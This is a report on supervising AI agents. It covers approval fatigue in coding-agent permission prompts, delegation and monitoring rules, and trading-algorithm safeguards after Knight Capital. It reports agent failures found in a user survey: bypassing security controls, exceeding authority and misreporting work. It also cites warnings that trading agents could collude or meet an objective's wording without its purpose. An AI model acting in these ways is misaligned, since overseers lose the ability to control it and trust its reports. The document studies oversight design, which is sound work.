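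A research vendor measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

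Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the test may understate how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Still, even if the refusal rate were double the measured 13.6 per cent, people would approve most dangerous commands.

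Combining human review with auto mode would have helped very little. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too, so adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily fix the problem of a supervisor sharing its workers' blind spots.

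A reviewer who is asked to check fewer orders could catch more of the bad ones. Suppose the retailer's reviewer checks every order and, worn down by the number of them, catches 5 per cent of the bad ones. If a filter passes on only the most suspicious orders, and the reviewer then catches 17 per cent of the bad ones among them, the reviewer will catch more bad orders overall as long as the filter passes on at least 30 per cent of all the bad orders, which is not a demanding standard.

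People also seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A retailer might get more from a person who reviews next week's buying plan than from one who approves each order under it.

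In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. In an erratic month, a similar system at the retailer might block many more orders and send them all to a person. That person would then have the most requests to review when careless approval is most dangerous.

### Failures that are hard to notice

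Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures they had found on Reddit into 23 kinds and also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the kinds and rated how serious and how noticeable each would be. Participants generally expected the more serious kinds to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, and also as hard to notice.

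These ratings are opinions about scenarios, given by 14 to 17 people for each kind of failure, and don't measure what people actually catch. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. This may be partly because people can't report failures they never noticed.

The failure most relevant to a market shock is what Mittal and colleagues call environment adaptation failure, in which an agent sticks to a plan after events have made it outdated. In a calm month, an agent with this fault looks the same as one without it. The failure made up only 0.5 per cent of the Reddit complaints, but it may not be rare, because the frequency of complaints on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced each failure.

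The most common longer-term response to a failure was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of the changes described by people who had experienced the failure. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had exceeded its authority, and to check its output themselves if it had misreported its work. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the job and now reads every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, yet rated the failure only slightly serious.

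A better instruction or a tighter permission takes a supervisor's attention once and can apply to every copy of the agent, while checking takes attention every time. The retailer should therefore save checking for failures that instructions and permissions can't prevent.

### How much of each task to delegate

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives a formal rule for deciding what agents may do and what people should check. For each type of task, the principal first records p, the share that agents get right before anyone corrects them. This share can differ greatly from the accuracy of the final result. If agents get 67 per cent right and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors, the final result is right 90 per cent of the time. A principal who gives agents more authority because of the 90 per cent figure is crediting them with the reviewers' work, which Azevedo calls masking.

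The success rate then sets a cap on the share of each task that agents may handle. Any cap that never falls as p rises will do. Beneath the caps, Azevedo chooses the delegated shares d that minimise the total burden of oversight while still getting enough work done correctly. The burden for each task is d²/√(p(1 − p)), which means that the cost of delegating more of any one task keeps rising. The solution is to set d at the cap or at the following amount, whichever is smaller:

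**d = Kp√(p(1 − p))**

K is the same for every task, and the principal raises it until the agents meet the target.

Suppose the retailer makes 100 decisions a month of each of three types: restocking staples, setting prices and ordering seasonal goods. It wants agents to get 120 of the 300 right without correction. It sets the cap at 2p − 1, so it doesn't delegate a task if the record on that task is no better than a coin toss. The first three columns of the table show the ordinary month.

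| Task | Success rate | Cap | Delegated | Success rate after the change | New cap | Delegated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staples | 0.90 | 80% | 43% | 0.90 | 80% | 67% |
| Prices | 0.80 | 60% | 51% | 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
| Seasonal goods | 0.80 | 60% | 51% | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |

Then the weather turns unpredictable, and last year's results become a poor guide to how well agents will order seasonal goods now. In Azevedo's model, the recorded success rate settles at a weighted average of the agents' true rate and a starting assumption, here 0.5. The true rate is weighted by how fast new results arrive, and the assumption by how fast old results lose relevance. If old results now lose relevance twice as fast as new ones arrive, the recorded rate falls from 0.80 to (0.8 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 0.60, even if the agents are as good as before.

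The cap on seasonal orders drops to 20 per cent, and the rule compensates by delegating more of the other two tasks. The number of delegated decisions barely changes, from 145 to 147, but people now have to place 80 seasonal orders instead of 49. If a person needs one minute for a staple, two for a price and six for a seasonal order, the decisions left to people take about 590 minutes instead of 450. Azevedo's rule does not account for this extra time. A retailer whose staff were already busy would have to lower its target, add staff or accept a higher cap.

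More evidence can restore some of the agents' authority. If the retailer triples the rate at which it collects new results for seasonal orders, the recorded rate rises to 0.68 and the cap to 36 per cent. If the agents' true rate has instead fallen to 0.5, the recorded rate falls to 0.5 and the cap to zero. But agents that place fewer orders also produce fewer results to learn from. The retailer can avoid this by having the agents propose every seasonal order, including those a person will place, and scoring the proposals later.

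One part of the rule is hard to defend. The formula for d peaks at a success rate of 0.75, so without the caps the rule would assign agents less than a third as much of a task with a success rate of 0.99 as of one with a rate of 0.75. Azevedo explains that reviewing a very reliable agent rarely finds errors. That is a good reason to review the agent less, but not to give it less work. If the retailer delegated its most reliable tasks first, it would reach 120 with 80 staples and 60 prices, and the change in the weather would not affect its agents.

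Using the recorded rate also confuses a lack of data with poor performance. A rate of 0.60 leads to the same cap whether it comes from three recent orders or from 3,000, although three orders are much weaker evidence about the agent and a much stronger reason to collect more results.

### Where to send the reviews

A review improves a delegated decision only if the decision was wrong and the reviewer catches the error. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors, reviewing 100 staple orders fixes about 7 errors and reviewing 100 prices fixes about 14. For seasonal orders, the expected number of errors fixed per 100 reviews rises from 14 to 28 when the recorded success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If all errors cost the same, the retailer should move its reviewers to the seasonal orders that agents still place.

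Azevedo also gives the smallest share of decisions that people must review to reach a quality target:

**(target − p) ÷ ((1 − p) × catch rate)**

For seasonal orders and a target of 85 per cent, the share of orders that must be reviewed rises from 36 per cent to 89 per cent after the change. If the target were 90 per cent, reviewing every order would not be enough, and the retailer would need better agents, better reviewers or a person to place the orders. In Ray's model, by contrast, monitoring per agent stays the same in a noisier market, because it serves only to measure effort.

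These figures depend on reviewers catching 70 per cent of errors however many orders they review, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that they won't. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, as the testers did with dangerous commands, reviewing every seasonal order would raise quality from 80 per cent to just under 83. The retailer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, as it would for an AI supervisor, and should do so at the end of a long day as well as at the start.

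When one agent's work feeds several others, Azevedo recommends correcting the earlier agent first, because the correction helps all the others. Gershkov and Winter advise checking later agents more closely, but their advice was about motivation, not errors.

### How often to come back

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before its quality falls below the target, by dividing the margin between achievable and target quality by the rate at which quality is drifting down. In a partly real example, a software-delivery process reconstructed from 2,400 items, the best achievable quality was 0.86 and the target was 0.75. After a deduction of 0.046 for complexity, the margin was 0.064. Quality was drifting down by 0.012 per period, so people would need to step in after about 5.3 periods, or about 2.7 if a shock doubled the drift.

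The formula may be most useful as a reminder that a principal with a thin margin has little time to react. It overestimated the time available by about 20 per cent in Azevedo's own simulations.

The other tests are also simulations. Across 28 conditions, predicted and simulated quality never differed by more than 0.002. But the simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, so the match mainly confirms the algebra. Sending work to suitable reviewers and checking uncertain items first raised the average success rate only from 0.545 to 0.579. Azevedo did not compare the rule with established methods for dividing effort under uncertainty. The model also assumes that agents' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for teams of similar language models.

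### What should prompt a new look

Azevedo's rule reacts to results, so it can be slow. The retailer may not know for weeks whether a seasonal order was good. Tomašev and colleagues would instead adjust oversight to the task and its environment, which a principal can often judge before any results arrive. They consider fixed checkpoints adequate in stable conditions, but when uncertainty is high, they recommend calling people in as problems arise. They also want stricter control over irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to a customer, than over drafts.

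Calling people in as problems arise assumes they have time to respond. But fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, falls just when agents start to need more help. For the retailer, a forecast of unusual weather would be reason enough to reconsider its ordering agents' authority before their success rate falls. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but they give no number.

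Supervisors can partly solve this by making decisions before the shock. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people lose the benefit of delegating if they review every action, but notice harm too late if they look only at overall patterns. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She decides in advance what rules it must follow and when it must stop and ask her, then reads the logs and improves the rules. The retailer could similarly require its ordering agent to ask whenever two demand forecasts differ by more than 30 per cent.

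The evidence behind an agent's authority can also have an expiry condition. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, so old test results gradually stop describing it. They recommend deciding in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for it. The retailer might let an ordering agent's record expire after three months, after a change of model, or as soon as weekly demand moves outside the range in which the agent built that record. It would still use Azevedo's gradual discounting for slow change and rely on the expiry condition for a sudden break.

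Some principals base monitoring on a system's capability, regardless of its record. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI stated that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, so a new model that capable gets full coverage before it has any record. The retailer could likewise review everything done by any agent that can commit more than a certain sum. It should set that limit in money rather than units, because an agent allowed to buy 1,000 units can lose twice as much when the price doubles.

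Even well-chosen triggers can go off together when one piece of news affects many of them, as a market swing can set off many real-time alerts at a trading firm. With seven agents and five minutes for each, the order in which a person answers matters, so the retailer should set it beforehand, starting with decisions that can't wait and would be expensive to get wrong. Agents further down the list need a safe fallback, such as repeating last month's quantity for staples and placing no seasonal orders until someone has reviewed them.

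## Trading algorithms: rules that restrict activity when markets move

On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US broker, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The software was ordinary code, not an AI agent, but the case shows that automated systems can act much faster than the people supervising them can respond.

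### How Knight lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The New York Stock Exchange was opening a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code for the router that sends its orders to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

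Power Peg was meant to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so now it didn't stop. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Together, these positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second.

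Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the position passed that limit in less than a second. The staff's monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was not connected to the router either.

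While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a failing system.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router, no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, and poor procedures for installing code and handling incidents. Knight had not caught these gaps in its reviews. The previous October, one of its desks had quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

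Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty added less than 3 per cent to Knight's losses. The stronger case for regulation is that other people were trading the same stocks. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half the volume.

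### Limits on orders before they go out

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the rule Knight broke. It requires brokers that can trade directly on an exchange to have controls designed to block any order that would take a customer or the firm itself past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The firm chooses the thresholds and must review the controls regularly. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

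The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), is more detailed. Firms must set price collars, which block orders outside a chosen price range. They must also cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages they send. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Orders count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them, whereas Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders. A firm can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers check it and a designated person approves it.

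One provision requires firms to adjust their market and credit limits as prices and liquidity change the effect of their orders on the market. The regulation gives no formula for this. For example, suppose an order for 10,000 shares normally moves the price by half a per cent, and the firm doesn't want to move it further. If the number of shares on offer at each price halves, an order for about 5,000 will have the same effect, so the firm should halve its cap on order size.

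### Watching, stopping and testing

EU firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time. The trader in charge of an algorithm does this, and so does a risk function that does not report to the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds.

Five seconds is a long time to let a fault like Knight's run. If the loss had grown in proportion to the position, a working $2 million position limit would have kept it to about $140,000. If an alert had come after five seconds and a person had taken another minute to stop the router, the loss would have been about $11 million, which is much less than the actual $460 million but 80 times the loss with the automatic limit.

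Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one. This "kill functionality" can't reverse completed trades, which caused Knight's losses, and it is useful only if the firm also stops the algorithm from sending new orders. The regulation therefore requires arrangements for shutting algorithms down without disrupting the market, and firms must test their continuity plans every year.

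The yearly stress test uses twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have shown Knight that its monitoring screen lagged under load, but it probably would not have exposed Power Peg, which was triggered only by a particular flag on a particular server. The test is also weak after six quiet months, when twice the peak may still be modest. EU rules also require someone designated by senior management to review each material change before it is made, which is closer to what Knight lacked.

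National supervisors can apply the same written rules differently. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is non-binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

### Circuit breakers

Exchanges also have rules that halt trading for everyone. Under the thresholds US exchanges introduced in 2013, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. Individual US shares have their own price bands, which follow the average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is normally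 5 per cent either way.

Price moves trigger these thresholds whatever the cause, so trading can halt before anyone finds the fault. But a fault that pushes some shares up and others down can fail to trigger them, because the index may hardly move.

### Which setting each rule changes

| Rule | What it changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital limits and order caps | Activity | An order would exceed the limit |
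| Price collars | Activity | An order's price is outside the range |
| Automatic switch-off after repeated runs (EU) | Activity | A strategy has run a set number of times |
| Cancelling all orders (EU) | Activity | In an emergency |
| Real-time monitoring and alerts (EU) | Monitoring | Whenever the firm is sending orders |
| Stress tests and reviews | Monitoring | On a schedule or before a change |
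| Exchange circuit breakers | Activity, for all traders | Prices move by a set percentage |

None of these rules changes the reward an algorithm optimizes or limits how many algorithms a firm can run. The EU regulation requires firms to have enough skilled staff to manage their algorithms, but it sets no ratio of staff to algorithms.

An order limit works differently from Ray's advice to run fewer agents when noise rises. In the earlier example with ten agents and one shared measure, a principal that changed nothing when noise quadrupled lost 125. If it had kept the same agents and rewards but limited each agent to half its usual effort, revenue would have fallen from 500 to 250. The compensation for risk would have stayed at 500, because it depends on the reward and the noise, not on how much the agents do. The principal would have lost 281 instead of 125.

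A limit works better when the value of the work is uncertain and the principal bears the risk. In the earlier example of this case, the principal earned nothing from ten agents on unchanged rewards once the uncertainty doubled. Limiting each agent to about 2.9 units of effort instead of 4 would raise profit to 23. Weaker rewards would raise it to 33, and reducing the team to five agents would raise it to 50.

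So limits are a rather blunt response to noise, but they have other advantages that neither example includes. Software can impose or lift a limit in a fraction of a second, and a limit works on agents that ignore rewards. Most importantly, a limit caps the damage from an order that should never have been sent, a kind of order that Ray's agents can't place.

### When a known trigger makes a fall worse

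China's stock exchanges began using a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell past both thresholds, reaching the second within minutes of the restart. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the mechanism from the next day.

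Critics blamed what economists call the magnet effect. If a halt looks likely, an investor who may need to sell later in the day has a reason to sell now, because they may not get the chance once trading stops. Each sale pushes prices closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives other investors the same reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about the future. In this model, a circuit breaker for falling prices lowers the price and makes it more volatile, so the market is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the circuit breaker. The effect strengthens as the price approaches the threshold.

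The two days in China fit the model but can't confirm it, because prices might have fallen nearly as far anyway. The yuan was weakening that week, and investors expected large shareholders to sell once a temporary ban ended.

The Chinese design also had an obvious weakness, because a further fall of only 2.1 per cent after the first halt was enough to close the market. In the US, the index must fall another 6.5 per cent after the first halt to cause a second, and the second halt does not end the day's trading. US trading halted at the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach the 13 per cent needed for a second halt on any of them. This is mild evidence in favour of wider gaps between thresholds, although the two countries' markets differ in many other ways.

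Another possible remedy is to hide the exact trigger. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* made trading venues publish their policies for managing volatility but let them keep the specific parameters private. Traders can still guess roughly where a trigger is and learn from each halt. Price bands that move with recent prices, like those for individual US shares, may have less of this problem because the band moves down during a gradual fall, but they also do less to stop such a fall.

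A retailer could create its own magnet effect by freezing all purchasing once its agents have spent 90 per cent of a shared budget. An agent that knows about the freeze has a reason to order early, particularly in a month when the others are spending fast. Giving each agent a reserved share of the budget would remove that reason. Lowering the limit on order size in steps, well before the money runs out, would at least make the rush less abrupt.

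### What supervisors say about AI agents that trade

Financial supervisors became more worried about AI agents between late 2025 and late 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* described the risks as "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

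The main worry is herding. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability warned that agents could make a bad market more volatile if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers (Breeden, 2026). Each firm's own limits do not prevent this. If 50 firms each sell $2 million of the same bond within their limits, the market still has to absorb $100 million. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features cause agents to herd.

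Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which would be a rare case of a supervisor changing what agents are rewarded for. Such goals would be hard to add. A penalty for selling into a falling market, for instance, would also discourage an agent from selling when its client needed cash. The experiments on incentives also suggest that agents may find ways to meet the wording of such an objective without serving its purpose.

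Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything agents do, and said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) reported this as a change for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, is more cautious. The risks it lists include agents that exceed their authority, reasoning that is hard to audit, and badly designed rewards. It only suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to involve people and how to restrict what agents can do, though FINRA's existing rules on supervision still apply. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives, put on the agenda of an October 2026 forum the question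 of whether its rules cover trades by autonomous agents.

EU rules already cover many such agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) quotes a definition under which trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, so an AI agent that chooses the price or quantity should count. The 2016 regulation exempts from its testing rules any algorithm that only decides what to trade and leaves people to place the orders by hand. That exemption looks less safe if people come to approve nearly everything the algorithm proposes, as happens with coding agents.

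These risks concern the future more than the present. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Human traders think agents that trade are still far off, partly because of the risk that one goes rogue (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in believing this, but nobody has yet reported a market crisis caused by AI agents, so supervisors base their case on simulations and on experience with simpler algorithms.

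### What carries over to other work

The trading safeguard most useful to a retailer is a limit in the ordering software, outside the agent's control, that blocks an order before it reaches the supplier. The limit should count undelivered orders as well as new ones. It should also cover all the agents together, because ten agents can each place a reasonable order for the same umbrella and together buy far too many. The retailer should record which agent placed each order so that it can stop one agent without stopping them all.

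Finance's rule that a person must restart a stopped system also transfers well, provided the person has to find out why it stopped. So does reviewing software changes as carefully as market changes. Knight disrupted a market that had been behaving normally, and a retailer's agents could do as much damage after a careless update as in an erratic month.

A trading halt is harder for a retailer to copy. When an exchange halts trading, all its traders stop together, so none loses business to another. A retailer that stops ordering stops alone, and its shelves empty while competitors restock. It should switch to its fallback orders for staples instead of stopping completely, and rehearse the switch in a quiet week.

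Numerical limits also catch only errors that show up in numbers. Software can tell when an order's price or quantity is far out of range, but it can't tell from the length of a customer-service agent's message that the agent has promised a refund the shop doesn't offer. The retailer can cap what the agent is able to do, such as the refunds it can pay out in a day, but somebody still has to read a sample of its messages.
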